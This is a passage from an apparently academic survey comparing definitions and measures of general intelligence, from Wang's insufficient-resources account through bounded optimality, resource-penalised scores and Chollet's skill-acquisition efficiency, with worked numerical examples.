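The *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* published Wang's article in 2019 and commentaries on it in 2020. In one of these, *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Crosby and Shevlin (2020) agreed that dealing efficiently with scarcity is a key marker of intelligence, but described two kinds of intelligent system that Wang's definition might leave out. A "Resilient Expert" has so much knowledge and so many backup methods that it never runs short. Their example is the bee, which navigates by landmarks, the sun, the polarisation of light on overcast days and a record of its speed and direction. A "Fragile Genius" does something brilliant but copes badly with shortage, like a great composer who can't reliably feed or clothe himself. They add that most people today are Fragile Geniuses, since few could find food or build a shelter without help.

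The bee is the weaker case because navigation is a single task, and Wang applies his condition to a system's overall situation, as Crosby and Shevlin acknowledge. They ask the reader to imagine an expert with ample resources in every domain, but such an expert is probably impossible in an open world. The composer is harder to dismiss. He has no sufficient procedure for writing a new symphony, so he copes with scarcity in music. But he copes with little else, and a definition that stresses openness seems to rate him too low.

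Crosby and Shevlin concluded that success at complex tasks should play a larger part. Wang's later work takes the opposite view. In *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, Wang (2022) calls the ability to solve particular problems "skill" or "expertise" and reserves "intelligence" for the ability to acquire such skill. On that view, the symphonies are evidence of intelligence only because the composer had to learn to write them.

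The warmest response came from Kristinn Thórisson of Reykjavik University, who was also one of the editors of the commentaries. In *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources* (2020), he called the definition the most important one yet proposed. He thinks only intelligence works out new ways of acting when knowledge, time or energy is short, and the definition singles out this ability. He argues that even an hour's walk through a city involves far too many interacting variables for anyone to calculate the responses beforehand. He proposed one amendment, because "adaptation" also describes evolution and even sand taking the shape of a bucket. He would require that the system or somebody else can add constraints at will, such as doing the dishes before noon, or without breaking any.

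Rapaport (2020), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, questioned the contrast between intelligence and computation. He points out that AI researchers have always used heuristics, and that a heuristic is itself an algorithm, which solves a different problem whose solution is good enough for the original one. A program can therefore follow fixed instructions and still accept the best answer its resources allow. This correction is fair, and Wang agrees that any computer ultimately runs algorithms. But using a heuristic doesn't meet the requirement of openness, because a heuristic for planning delivery routes still can't do anything else.

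In *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin called Wang's definition "perfectly fine as 'a' definition" but would not endorse it as "the" definition, because he thinks the field benefits from having several (Stone, 2020). He did not object to the resource clause itself, but he complained that "insufficient knowledge and resources" becomes clear only after two and a half pages of explanation. This is a serious complaint because Wang had listed exactness among his own criteria for a good definition. A reader who knew only the one-sentence version could easily take "insufficient" to mean "finite".

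Sutton (2020), in *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence*, started from the AI founder's definition of intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", which, unlike Wang's, sets no limit on resources. Sutton focused on the word "goals". He counts a system as achieving goals if it is more useful to understand it by its outcomes than by its mechanism. Someone using a thermostat would naturally say it is trying to keep the room warm, while someone repairing it would think about the mechanism. Wang, by contrast, needs to know something about the mechanism before he can call a system intelligent.

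### Xu's axiom

In *What is Meant by AGI?* (2024), Bowen Xu, also at Temple University, tries to state a minimal consensus about AGI. He adopts two axioms: an intelligent system can learn, and it has limited memory and processing speed "both in practice and in theory". He considers both too intuitive to need further argument. The words "in theory" rule out AIXI. He includes them because a theorist who assumes unlimited memory will overlook forgetting, which a real system has to do sensibly once it has more data than it can store.

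Xu says "limited" where Wang says "insufficient", so that ordinary machine learning can count as intelligent. He then defines general intelligence by adding an open environment, one that may change fundamentally and sets no clear boundary on the problems to be solved. Limited resources are insufficient in such an environment because some task will eventually exceed them. Xu's definitions make the structure of Wang's idea clearer than Wang does, because they show that the insufficiency comes mainly from the openness of the environment.

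Legg and Hutter would say that a limit common to all real systems is superfluous, and calling the clause an axiom doesn't answer that objection. Xu agrees with them about special-purpose algorithms, where the user can buy more hardware. He thinks general-purpose systems are different, and his argument from openness supports this, since no amount of hardware is enough for an unlimited range of tasks.

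Under Wang's definitions, a brute-force search program isn't intelligent, however hard the problems it solves, because it doesn't learn. A microbe may be intelligent if it learns. A typical machine-learning system is intelligent during training but not during testing, when its developers have stopped changing it. A language model with fixed internal numbers would count as intelligent only if it could adapt in some other way, perhaps by using what it has read earlier in a conversation.

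### Bennett on software without a body

Bennett (2025), in *What The F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, prefers Wang's definition to Legg and Hutter's for another reason. He criticizes AIXI for "computational dualism", a term that alludes to the philosopher René Descartes, who thought the pineal gland in the brain linked an immaterial mind to the body. He says AI researchers have kept the separate mind and replaced the gland with a Turing machine, an abstract model of a computer.

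He puts the point in symbols. Let $f_1$ be a piece of software, $f_2$ the hardware that turns it into behaviour, and $f_3$ the environment, which returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. The outcome is

$$f_3(f_2(f_1))$$

and a change in $f_2$ can alter it while $f_1$ stays the same. A chess program that wins on a fast computer may run out of time on a slow one. Bennett concludes that claims about the intelligence of software alone are pointless.

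This is a good objection to ranking programs in the abstract, and it is closely related to the problem that AIXI's performance depends on the choice of reference machine. It is weaker against the formula for universal intelligence. Legg and Hutter count anything that acts as an agent, so a tester can treat a program and its computer as one agent, although the weights on the environments still depend on the reference machine. The objection shows that evaluators have to specify the hardware, but it doesn't show that intelligence requires scarcity, because the hardware they specify could be very powerful.

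Bennett says that Wang's definition makes it possible to avoid dualism and in any case implies an ability to satisfy goals in many environments. But Wang describes adaptation as an attempt that may fail, so his account doesn't imply that ability.

### Does a faster computer make a system less intelligent?

If intelligence means coping with insufficient resources, a hardware upgrade might seem to reduce it. Suppose a courier firm's planning program has one second to choose the order of ten stops. There are 3,628,800 possible orders, and at a million a second the program would need 3.6 seconds to check them all, so it has to rely on what it has learned from earlier rounds. The firm then buys a computer a thousand times faster, which checks every order in about four milliseconds. As long as the program knows the roads, it can now choose the order by computation alone, without relying on earlier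 rounds.

Wang can still say that the program is as intelligent as before, because his condition applies to how the system works overall, not to each task. Shortage also returns quickly in an open environment. Fifteen stops can be visited in about 1.3 trillion orders, which the new computer would need 22 minutes to check. More speed also won't supply information the program lacks, such as the fact that a bridge closed this morning.

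A program that will only ever get ten stops on familiar roads is an awkward case, and the word "capacity" in the definition matters here. Rapaport quotes Daniel Schlegel's remark that, without this word, an action would stop being intelligent once it no longer required adaptation. Because the definition refers to a capacity, the program keeps its intelligence after the upgrade, much as a swimmer on dry land keeps her ability to swim.

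This reading also weakens Legg and Hutter's example of machines built on a vastly more powerful kind of computation. Those machines would count as intelligent if they could cope with a shortage of resources, even if they seldom had to. A machine that could only search exhaustively still wouldn't count. But this condition is looser than Wang seems to intend, since he describes insufficient resources as the normal working environment of an intelligent system.

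Upgrades are a bigger problem for definitions that divide achievement by resources. The essay *Playing Taboo with Intelligence* points out that a gift of ten billion dollars would help someone achieve goals without making them more intelligent, and proposes dividing a system's ability to achieve its goals by the resources it uses. Suppose a program completes 50 tasks on one computer and 60 on a computer ten times as powerful. If the first computer counts as one unit of computing power, the program's score falls from 50 tasks per unit to 6, so on this definition the upgrade makes it less intelligent.

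### Ranking systems and setting a human level

Wang regards intelligence as a matter of degree, but he doesn't think a fixed set of problems can measure it. Human IQ tests work fairly well because people start life with similar abilities, so a better problem-solver has probably been a better learner. Computers don't have a common starting point, and a designer can build a system that does well on an IQ test but can't learn anything.

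In 2022 he proposed looking at how skill changes. Let $S(t)$ be a system's problem-solving skill at time $t$, and $S'(t)$ the rate at which it is improving. Wang distinguishes four patterns:

| Type of system | Skill, $S(t)$ | Rate of improvement, $S'(t)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | Constant | Zero |
| Machine learning as usually practised | Rises, then levels off | Falls to zero |
| Adaptation, as in NARS | Keeps rising | Roughly constant |
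| Superintelligence | Keeps rising | Keeps rising |

Wang equates intelligence with the rate and regards the last row as only a theoretical possibility. His view overlaps with Chollet's in that both concern how efficiently a system gains skill, but he considers Chollet's ARC puzzles too narrowly visual to use on NARS.

A rate of improvement depends on the scale used to measure skill. Suppose that in a week one system goes from 10 correct answers out of 100 to 30, and another from 90 to 99. The first gained more correct answers, 20 against 9, but the second eliminated a larger share of its errors, 90 per cent against 22. An examiner could call either one the faster learner, depending on which figure the examiner prefers. The rate also depends on whether it is measured per hour or per example. A faster computer may raise the hourly rate without changing how much the system learns from each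 example, so an upgrade could make the system more intelligent by the first measure but not by the second. Wang judges the part of NARS that allocates time and memory by another standard, how efficiently it uses them.

He doesn't expect a complete ranking of systems. Even two versions of NARS may each do better in a different environment, and he thinks comparisons between systems built on very different ideas of intelligence are meaningless. The closest he comes to a score is a percentile, in which a system that is more intelligent than $p$ per cent of the others compared with it has an "IQ" of $p$. This score depends on which other systems are included. If a system beats 80 of 100 others, its score is 80, and adding 100 weaker systems raises it to 90 even though the system hasn't changed.

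Bennett offers a different ordering, in which one system is more adaptable than another if it completes every task the other does and some more. This avoids arbitrary weights but leaves most pairs of systems unranked, because each system can usually do something the other can't. He counts a system as AGI if it adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. If he is using the same ordering here, a machine that fails at even one task the scientist can do would not qualify.

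Wang sets no human-level threshold. He argues that a robot with different senses and a different history from a person's should not be expected to behave like one, and that testing it on human problems would be pointless. He is equally doubtful about levels above the human one. He says that if intelligence is a set of principles, machines that follow them may be more powerful than people at certain problems but will remain comprehensible, and anything beyond that would be better called an "artificial god". This settles what to call such machines, but it doesn't show that people could follow what they were doing.

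His definition therefore distinguishes kinds of system but gives little indication of how capable they are. NARS starts with few skills and is supposed to acquire more, so a machine could qualify as generally intelligent before it could do anyone's job. A machine that could do most jobs would not qualify if its designers had prepared it for each of them and it could learn nothing new.

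## Measuring performance within a fixed budget

Under Wang's definition, a system can count as intelligent even if it can do very little. Other researchers measure intelligence by success at tasks, as Legg and Hutter do, but compare only agents that fit within stated limits on computation, time or memory.

The idea comes partly from economics. Economists used to model people and firms as perfectly rational, always choosing whatever brought the greatest expected benefit. Herbert Simon objected that real people and firms have limited time and limited ability to deliberate, and proposed studying "bounded rationality" instead. His work concentrated on satisficing, in which the decision-maker sets an aspiration level in advance, considers options until one reaches it, and stops. Someone selling a house might take the first offer above $300,000 instead of waiting to hear from every possible buyer.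 Satisficing is a fair description of how many people behave, but it is not a general account of what someone with limited time ought to do.

### The best program for a given machine

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), by the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian, proposed a standard for limited machines after explaining why older standards fail. A perfectly rational agent takes the best action at every instant, but computing that action takes time, so no such agent exists outside trivial environments. AI researchers had mostly worked towards a weaker standard, "calculative rationality", which a program meets if it eventually returns the action that would have been right when it started thinking. A chess program of this kind picks the right move but may take $10^{50}$ times too long. Millennium, the imaginary machine that needs a thousand years for each answer, has the same fault.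 The statistician I. J. Good had suggested optimising the deliberation as well, so that the agent runs whichever calculation is most worth the time it takes. But choosing which calculation to run also takes computation, and is often the harder problem.

Russell and Subramanian's way out is to compare whole programs, since programs are what designers control. Let $M$ be a machine, $\mathcal{L}_M$ the set of programs it can run and $\mathbf{E}$ a set of environments, each with a probability. $V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$ is the score to expect when $M$ runs program $l$ in those environments. A bounded-optimal program, $l^*$, is one that no other program for the machine can outscore:

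$$V(l^*, M, \mathbf{E}) \ge V(l, M, \mathbf{E}) \quad \text{for every } l \in \mathcal{L}_M$$

The machine executes a limited number of instructions in each time step. If the program has not chosen an action by then, the machine does nothing or repeats its last action, and the environment continues to the next step. In Legg and Hutter's formula, the environment does not change until the program has chosen an action, however long that takes.

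Under tournament rules, a chess program that searches every line of play to the end would choose perfect moves but lose on time. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold about $2^{67{,}000{,}000}$ different programs, and at least one of them has the best expected result against a given group of grandmasters under the same rules. A bounded-optimal chess program for that computer therefore exists, although nobody knows which one it is.

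Bounded optimality is still a behavioural standard, because Russell and Subramanian judge an agent by what it does and don't require it to reason or plan. A program can meet the standard without being very capable. Even the best possible program for a pocket calculator's chip would do badly at most tasks. Bounded optimality measures how well a program uses its machine, but a definition of general intelligence presumably needs a high $V$ across many tasks, since $V$ measures how much the program and machine achieve together. Russell and Subramanian suggested that AI as a field could be the study of bounded optimality, with complex environments and reasonably powerful computers in mind, but they allowed that this suggestion might not last.

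### A mail sorter with an uncertain deadline

Their main example is a machine that reads the address on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. It has to act before the next letter arrives, or it jams. In a toy version, the machine has three rules for choosing an action, and the slower rules are better:

| Rule | Running time | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| $r_1$ | 2 seconds | 0.2 |
| $r_2$ | 5 seconds | 0.5 |
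| $r_3$ | 7 seconds | 0.7 |

If the deadline is known, the best program is the best single rule that finishes in time, which is $r_2$ for a six-second deadline. If every second of delay reduces the reward by a fixed amount, the best program is the rule with the highest reward after that reduction.

Suppose instead that the deadline is uncertain. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten seconds, and a signal announces it. The machine can then run several rules in order and act on the best answer it has when the signal comes. Running $r_3$ alone gives an expected reward of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, because the rule finishes in time only 30 per cent of the time. Running $r_1$ and then $r_2$ gives 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is the best possible with these rules. Running $r_2$ alone also gives 0.25, but it leaves the machine with no answer half the time, compared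 with a fifth of the time for the sequence.

In a fuller simulation, Russell and Subramanian gave the sorter 40 neural networks with different running times. The slower networks were more accurate. At the best feeding rate, about six letters a minute, the optimal sequence of networks beat the best single network by about 7 per cent on the same hardware. The sequence also performed better when letters arrived at irregular intervals.

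The budget in this example covers only running the program. A designer uses an algorithm to find the optimal sequence beforehand, and that algorithm's computation doesn't count toward the budget. Russell and Subramanian also treat learning as something that happens outside the agent. Excluding this computation makes little difference for a mail sorter, but for a large language model the search for a good program is the training run, which may require the most computation.

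### Coping with an unknown deadline

A slightly faster chip can change which program is strictly optimal. Russell and Subramanian therefore defined a looser property, asymptotic bounded optimality, on the model of complexity theory, which ignores constant factors in running time. Let $V^*(l, M, n)$ be program $l$'s lowest score on machine $M$ in any environment of complexity $n$, and let $kM$ be the same machine made $k$ times faster. The program is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are constants $k$ and $n_0$ such that

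$$V^*(l, kM, n) \ge V^*(l', M, n)$$

for every rival program $l'$ and every $n$ above $n_0$. In other words, the program is along the right lines if a machine faster by some fixed factor is all it needs to match any rival. A program that takes $2^n$ steps to solve an ordinary computing problem fails this test if another program takes $n^2$, because no fixed factor closes the gap.

Millennium takes about 8.8 million times as long as Hour, the machine that answers in an hour. Suppose they run different programs on the same hardware, and Hour's is asymptotically bounded-optimal. Millennium's program also qualifies, with a very large $k$, if the ratio stays the same on harder questions, but not if it grows without limit. The definition can therefore distinguish exhaustive search from a program that is slower by a constant factor, without setting a time limit. The size of $k$ still matters in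 practice, and Russell and Subramanian say they would be happy with an asymptotically bounded-optimal program unless $k$ were enormous.

They also showed how to build a program that can handle any deadline without knowing it in advance. It runs the best program for a one-second deadline, then the best for two seconds, four, eight and so on, and when time runs out, it returns the best answer so far. On a machine four times as fast, it does at least as well as the best program designed for the actual deadline does on the original machine.

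The factor of four comes from roughly doubling the work twice. Suppose the deadline comes just after four seconds. To be sure of matching a program designed for that deadline, the combined program must finish its eight-second component, which is up to twice as much work. By then it has also run the components for one, two and four seconds, which nearly doubles the work again. The total is 15 seconds of computation, which the faster machine finishes in 3.75 seconds.

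With the three sorting rules, the combined program runs nothing for the one-second deadline, $r_1$ for the two-second deadline, $r_1$ again for the four-second deadline and $r_3$ for the eight-second deadline. On the faster machine, it produces an answer worth 0.2 after half a second and one worth 0.7 after 2.75 seconds. The optimal sequence on the original machine takes two seconds to produce an answer worth 0.2 and seven to produce one worth 0.5. On the original machine, the combined program would not finish $r_3$ until the eleventh second, and its expected reward would be 0.16, compared with 0.25 for the optimal sequence.

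The program needs a signal when the deadline arrives or, without one, a target quality at which to stop. The factor is also larger if the component programs are themselves only asymptotically optimal. Even so, the result somewhat weakens the complaint that any time limit in a definition is arbitrary, because a designer with hardware four times as fast can use one program for every deadline. An examiner comparing programs that lack this construction still has to pick a deadline, and that choice may decide which program wins.

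### Adding limits to universal intelligence

Russell and Subramanian leave the choice of environments to the designer. Orseau and Ring, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), combined their approach with universal intelligence, which covers every computable environment. An agent built to maximise the original measure, they point out, would compute for ever and never act. They therefore allow the agent $\tilde{t}$ steps of computation in each round and $\tilde{l}$ bits of memory for its code and its working. If it misses the limit, a default action takes effect. The ideal agent is then

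$$\pi^* = \operatorname{argmax}_{\pi \in \Pi^{\tilde{t},\tilde{l}}} V(\pi)$$

where $\Pi^{\tilde{t},\tilde{l}}$ is the set of programs within the limits and $V$ is the expected score. The programs may rewrite themselves, because in each round a program outputs both an action and the code it will run next. Nobody can compute which program wins, since the weights on the environments are still incomputable. But the winner is an ordinary program that a real machine could run, which is not true of AIXI.

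Later papers have taken similar approaches. One is *Resource-Relativized Legg-Hutter Intelligence*, from the 2025 AGI conference. In another, *Intervention Complexity as a Canonical Reward and a Measure of Intelligence*, McCane (2026) proposed a measure that takes a resource function as an explicit input.

In all the formulas so far, the agent runs on a private computer that nothing in the environment can touch, but a real computer is part of the world, and people can unplug it, add memory or alter its program. Orseau and Ring went on to treat the agent as part of its environment. As an intermediate case, they let the environment read and change the agent's code while an outside device still runs it. No agent can then be as good as every other agent in all environments, because for any agent there is an environment that never rewards it and always gives every other agent full reward.

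In their final version, the environment does the agent's thinking too. The value of a history is

$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t}) \left[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\right]$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the agent's state at time $t$, and $\rho$ is the probability that the world puts it in that state, given everything before. The designers supply $u$, the value of the history so far, and $\gamma_t$, the weight of each moment. The formula has no separate terms for actions or thinking time, because both are changes in the state of the world.

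Orseau and Ring's example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. The agent is a small square of cells containing a pattern they call its heart. It scores 1 for each moment the heart survives. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can destroy the heart. The best agent is the starting pattern whose heart lasts longest on average, and it may have to detect and dodge gliders. Any deliberation consists of cells in the same grid switching on and off, and gliders keep coming while it happens.

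This formula has no limit on computing time, because the world determines how much computation the agent gets. The only remaining limit is on the length of the initial program, which Orseau and Ring interpret as the number of bits programmers are ready to write.

Under this version, part of Legg and Hutter's argument that a resource clause is unnecessary holds up. Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't penalize slow thinking, but in the Game of Life an agent that thinks slowly can lose its heart, so a definition that measures only success does take speed into account. However, somebody has to specify $\rho$, which amounts to a model of the universe, and Orseau and Ring admit that they greatly lack insight into it. They also concede that for narrow AI their framework may be a step backward from Russell's, because it makes the agent's actions harder to reason about.

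### Dividing performance by resources

Another approach is to let every agent compete but mark it down for what it uses. Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, began with "pragmatic general intelligence", an agent's expected success at goals in environments, where both the goals and the environments come from a distribution that suits the agent's world. His "efficient pragmatic general intelligence" divides the success by the computation spent on it. If an agent spends a known amount $Q$ on each goal, the score is

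$$\sum_{\mu, g} p(\mu, g)\, \frac{V^\pi_{\mu,g}}{Q_{\mu,g}}$$

where $p(\mu, g)$ is the probability of meeting goal $g$ in environment $\mu$, and $V^\pi_{\mu,g}$ is how well the agent does. Goertzel restated both measures in *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), where the amount of computation can also vary by chance.

Dividing performance by computation can produce odd rankings. Suppose a tiny program succeeds on 1 per cent of tasks using one unit of computation per task, and a large system succeeds on 90 per cent using a thousand. The tiny program scores 0.01 and the large system 0.0009, so the tiny program is ranked as about eleven times as intelligent even though it fails almost every task. Reporting the undivided score as well would reduce this problem, but it would produce two rankings.

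In a 2008 exchange with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson objected to dividing performance by resources. Yudkowsky had defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization" and measured optimisation in bits. An agent achieves 40 bits if only one in $2^{40}$ possible outcomes would be as good as the one it brings about. He had suggested measuring efficiency by dividing this number by the resources used. Hanson replied that this "makes little sense" and that Yudkowsky should think of a production function, which economists use to describe how output depends on every input. One could then ask how much more output an extra unit of each input would bring.

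Yudkowsky answered in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* and largely agreed that division was naive. He imagined a mind that achieves 40 bits with a trillion operations and another that achieves 80 bits with two trillion. The ratio is the same, but he thought the 80-bit mind was probably much better designed. If each operation were one random guess, a trillion operations would achieve about 40 bits and two trillion only about 41, which supports his view.

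He still wanted resources to count somehow. Otherwise natural selection, which has had 3.85 billion years and perhaps $10^{44}$ experiments, might look as intelligent as human engineers, who he thought would do vastly better with the same resources. He doubted that economics could supply a single figure, because ideas and essays are not interchangeable units, and using market prices only leaves other people to work out their value. He conceded that he really had only an ordering "based on superior performance with the same resources", and that he might have to be content with a partial ordering, which leaves some pairs of systems unranked.

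Yudkowsky also complained that Hanson's rates of change still divided extra output by extra input. That is true of the rate at any one point, but a production function describes the whole curve. A commenter on the post made the related suggestion that a measure of intelligence should include how well a mind uses additional resources.

### Two systems that change places

An invented example shows why two systems may have no ranking. Systems A and B attempt the same set of tasks, first with a limit of one dollar per task and then with a limit of a thousand:

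| System | Success at $1 per task | Success at $1,000 per task |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 65% |
| B | 30% | 90% |

A succeeds twice as often as B on a small budget, but B succeeds far more often on a large one, perhaps because it can check its work and try again while A just repeats itself. If each system's success rate rises by a constant number of percentage points with every tenfold increase in spending, they are equal at about $43 a task, where both succeed on roughly 63 per cent of tasks.

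If success rate is divided by dollars spent, A at one dollar scores about 670 times higher than B at a thousand. But A's low price doesn't help a customer whose task is among the 35 per cent that A can't do even for a thousand dollars. To average performance over budgets, somebody must first decide how often each budget applies. If the only budgets are one dollar and a thousand, A has the higher average when more than about 45 per cent of tasks have the one-dollar limit, and otherwise B does. The choice of weights can reverse the result, as the choice of reference machine can in Legg and Hutter's formula.

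Some comparisons hold at every budget. A system C that succeeded on 70 per cent of tasks at one dollar and 95 per cent at a thousand would beat A and B at both budgets. Someone with both A and B can also build a combined system that sends tasks to A when the budget is below $43 and to B when it is above. The combination is never worse than either, for much the same reason that Russell and Subramanian's combined program can handle every deadline. A reversal therefore means that A and B are good at different things, not that capability is a matter of taste, and a claim that one is more capable needs to specify a budget.

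### A test that starts at one microsecond

An examiner who doesn't know how fast a system is has to guess at a suitable time limit. In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) tried to solve this problem with an "anytime" test, which suits agents of any speed and gives a score whenever the examiner stops it. They argued that if a definition of intelligence ignores time, building intelligence will look easier than it is, because an exhaustive search might qualify.

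Time enters their test in two ways. One concerns the environments, which must respond promptly if the test is ever to finish. Instead of Kolmogorov complexity, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe start from a version by the computer scientist Leonid Levin that also counts running time:

$$Kt(x) = \min_p \{\,\ell(p) + \log \text{time}(p)\,\}$$

With base-2 logarithms, doubling a program's running time adds as much to the complexity as making the program one bit longer. An adaptation for interactive environments uses the environment's slowest response within a set number of rounds. This keeps slow environments from dominating the test but puts no limit on the agent.

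The agent's speed matters because each environment lasts for a fixed period of real time. Rewards run from −1 to 1, and the examiner uses environments in which random behaviour earns zero on average. If the score were a simple average of the rewards, an agent could act at random until it was ahead and then stop. To prevent this, the score leaves out some of an agent's later moves if it is idle at the end. If an agent makes ten moves in the first 30 seconds of a minute and then stops, only its first five count.

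The test begins with the simplest environments and allows a microsecond for the first. Each new environment lasts one and a half times as long as the one before. It is more complex if the agent has just done well and simpler if the agent has done badly. The final score is the average over all the environments used.

A rough calculation shows how the length of the test affects the result. After nearly three minutes, an agent has been through 45 environments. A person who needs a second to react has had time to act in only the last ten, so the person's maximum average reward is about 0.22. A sufficiently fast machine could collect rewards in almost all 45. If the test continues for an hour, the person's maximum average rises to about 0.33, and with unlimited time it approaches 1. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe acknowledge that the time available for the test determines how much speed matters. Their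 method spares the examiner from guessing an agent's speed in advance, but choosing when to stop the test still sets a budget.

### Majumdar's budget-indexed definition

Majumdar builds his five-part resource budget into the meaning of any claim about AGI. In his notation, the claim that an agent $A$ is an AGI has the form

$$\text{AGI}(A \mid \mathcal{T}, \mu, \Pi, B)$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ is a family of tasks, $\mu$ is how often each task comes up, $\Pi$ is the method of scoring and $B$ is the budget. On this view, "A is an AGI" is unfinished in the way that "Lyon is north of" is unfinished.

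An agent has to meet nine conditions. The one for breadth is

$$\mathbb{P}_{\tau \sim \mu}\big(\Pi(\tau, A; B) \ge \theta\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

With $\theta$ at 0.8 and $\delta$ at 0.1, for example, the agent must score at least 0.8 on at least 90 per cent of the tasks, within the budget. It must also become competent at a new task after limited practice, and benefit from experience with earlier tasks. If it can do two tasks separately, it must usually be able to do them in combination without an explosive increase in resources, such as exponential growth as tasks combine. Other conditions concern robustness, autonomy, the use of tools, well-judged confidence and respect for constraints.

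Majumdar's definition requires an agent to meet all nine conditions, one of which is that it must do measurably better with tools than without them. An agent that already gets a perfect score without tools cannot improve, so the definition excludes it, however small the budget it needs.

His reason for including $B$ is that average performance usually changes with the budget, so a false claim of generality may become true if somebody buys more computers. If an AGI had to succeed on 80 per cent of the tasks, invented system B would qualify at a thousand dollars, but neither system would qualify at one dollar. An announcement that B is an AGI would leave out the budget it requires, which is what a customer most needs to know.

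Majumdar goes further and says that claims without these details are undefined rather than false, and that AGI timelines that omit the tasks and evaluation method are "category errors". This seems too strong. People say that water boils at 100 degrees without mentioning air pressure, and listeners assume sea level. Speakers can likewise leave an obvious budget unstated, or make a claim that holds across a range of budgets, such as "B beats A above $43 a task". A forecaster can state the tasks and the budget and then give a date. The complaint is fair when nobody can tell which budget the speaker meant.

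His proofs also establish less about budgets than his conclusions suggest, because most of them concern the mix of tasks. To show that an agent can gain or lose the status of AGI, he takes one task it does well and one it does badly, and makes each in turn the entire test. Nobody would use a one-task test to measure generality. He also calls the status fragile under arbitrarily small changes in the mix, but his theorem needs a change larger than the permitted failure rate. If an agent may fail 10 per cent of tasks, the theorem guarantees a loss of status only when more than 10 per cent of the test can change.

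Finally, he argues that no program can correctly decide, for every agent, whether it is an AGI. He relies on Rice's theorem, which extends the undecidability of the halting problem to almost every question about what programs do. A budget weakens this argument. If the list of tasks is finite and the budget caps the number of steps, an examiner can in principle run any agent on every task until it finishes or reaches the cap, without having to determine whether it would eventually stop.

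## Measuring how efficiently a system learns: Chollet and the ARC tests

Most of these budgets limit what a system uses while it works on a task. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, was more interested in what the system had before it started. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that we can't infer much about a system's intelligence from its skill at a task without also knowing how much knowledge its developers built in and how much practice it had.

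### How developers can buy skill

Chollet thinks a developer can give a system almost any level of skill at a known task without making it intelligent, for example by building in the knowledge. An engineer who solves an IQ-test question and writes the solution as a program has shown intelligence, but the program is no more intelligent than the paper on which a mathematician writes a proof.

The other way is to supply data. Suppose a program stores millions of positions from a video game, with a good move for each. Given a new position, it finds the most similar stored one and copies the move. With enough recorded play of any video game, this program could master that game, but the data would not help it with a game for which it had no recordings.

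In people, skill is good evidence of intelligence. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it, and could presumably have learned something else. The same inference fails for a chess program. Much like Wang, Chollet explains the "AI effect" by saying that observers had credited the program with intelligence that belonged to the researchers who wrote it.

This is a strong argument against testing a system on one skill that its developers knew about. It is weaker against Legg and Hutter's measure, which covers every computable environment, though Leike and Hutter's finite table of AIXI's first moves suggests that a system could in principle score well even there by using stored answers. Chollet objects to universal intelligence for a different reason. He compares human intelligence to physical fitness, which is broad but still suited to a particular kind of body and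 planet. People are good at finding their way around in two dimensions but very bad at it in four. He therefore thinks a measure has to specify a range of tasks, and that for now it should be the human range.

### The formula

Chollet defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". He distinguishes the learner from the "skill program" it produces. If a training procedure produces a network that plays one game, the network is the skill program, and any intelligence belongs to the procedure.

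For each task, Chollet takes the shortest program that performs well enough and traces where its information comes from. Prior knowledge, $P$, is the share the learner has at the start. Experience, $E$, is the share that practice supplies, counting only information that is relevant and new to the learner. Generalisation difficulty, $G$, is the share still missing after combining the learner's starting knowledge with the shortest program that would have performed perfectly during practice.

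Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with points on a line. A learner sees that −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true". The shortest rule that fits both is "true above zero", but this rule fails if the next point is −0.1 and its label is "true". A longer program that stored both old points and copied the label of the nearer one would have been right. Generalisation is difficult here because the shortest rule that fits the old points leaves out information needed to label the new one.

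Slightly simplified, the measure is

$$I = \operatorname{Avg}_{T}\left[\,w_T\,\theta_T\,\frac{G_T}{P_T + E_T}\right]$$

where the average runs over the tasks $T$, $\theta_T$ is the level of skill the learner has to reach, and $w_T$ is how much the examiner values that skill. The full version also averages over the different courses of practice a learner might go through, and gives no credit for those in which it never reaches the required skill.

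Here are three invented learners that all end up playing the same game equally well:

| Learner | Difficulty, $G$ | Prior knowledge, $P$ | Experience, $E$ | $G/(P+E)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Slow | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.67 |
| Coached | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

They would all score the same on a test of skill. On Chollet's measure, Slow scores lower than Quick because it needed to see the same things more than once. Coached scores worst because its developers gave it nearly all the solution, which raises $P$ and leaves it little to work out. Fixing the level of skill avoids the odd rankings that Goertzel's ratio can produce.

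Nobody can calculate these numbers for a real system, because the formula relies on Kolmogorov complexity, as universal intelligence does. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, shows how much the choice of programming language can change the result. If a solution takes 100 bits and 1 bit is missing, $G$ is 0.01. In a language that makes every program a million bits longer, the ratio becomes 1,000,001 to 1,000,100, or almost 1. Gurevich likes the idea of skill-acquisition efficiency but thinks the mathematics is inspiration rather than a foundation. Chollet's practical advice, which doesn't need the mathematics, is to compare systems with similar prior knowledge and see which one reaches a set level of skill with the least experience.

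### Computation as an optional extra

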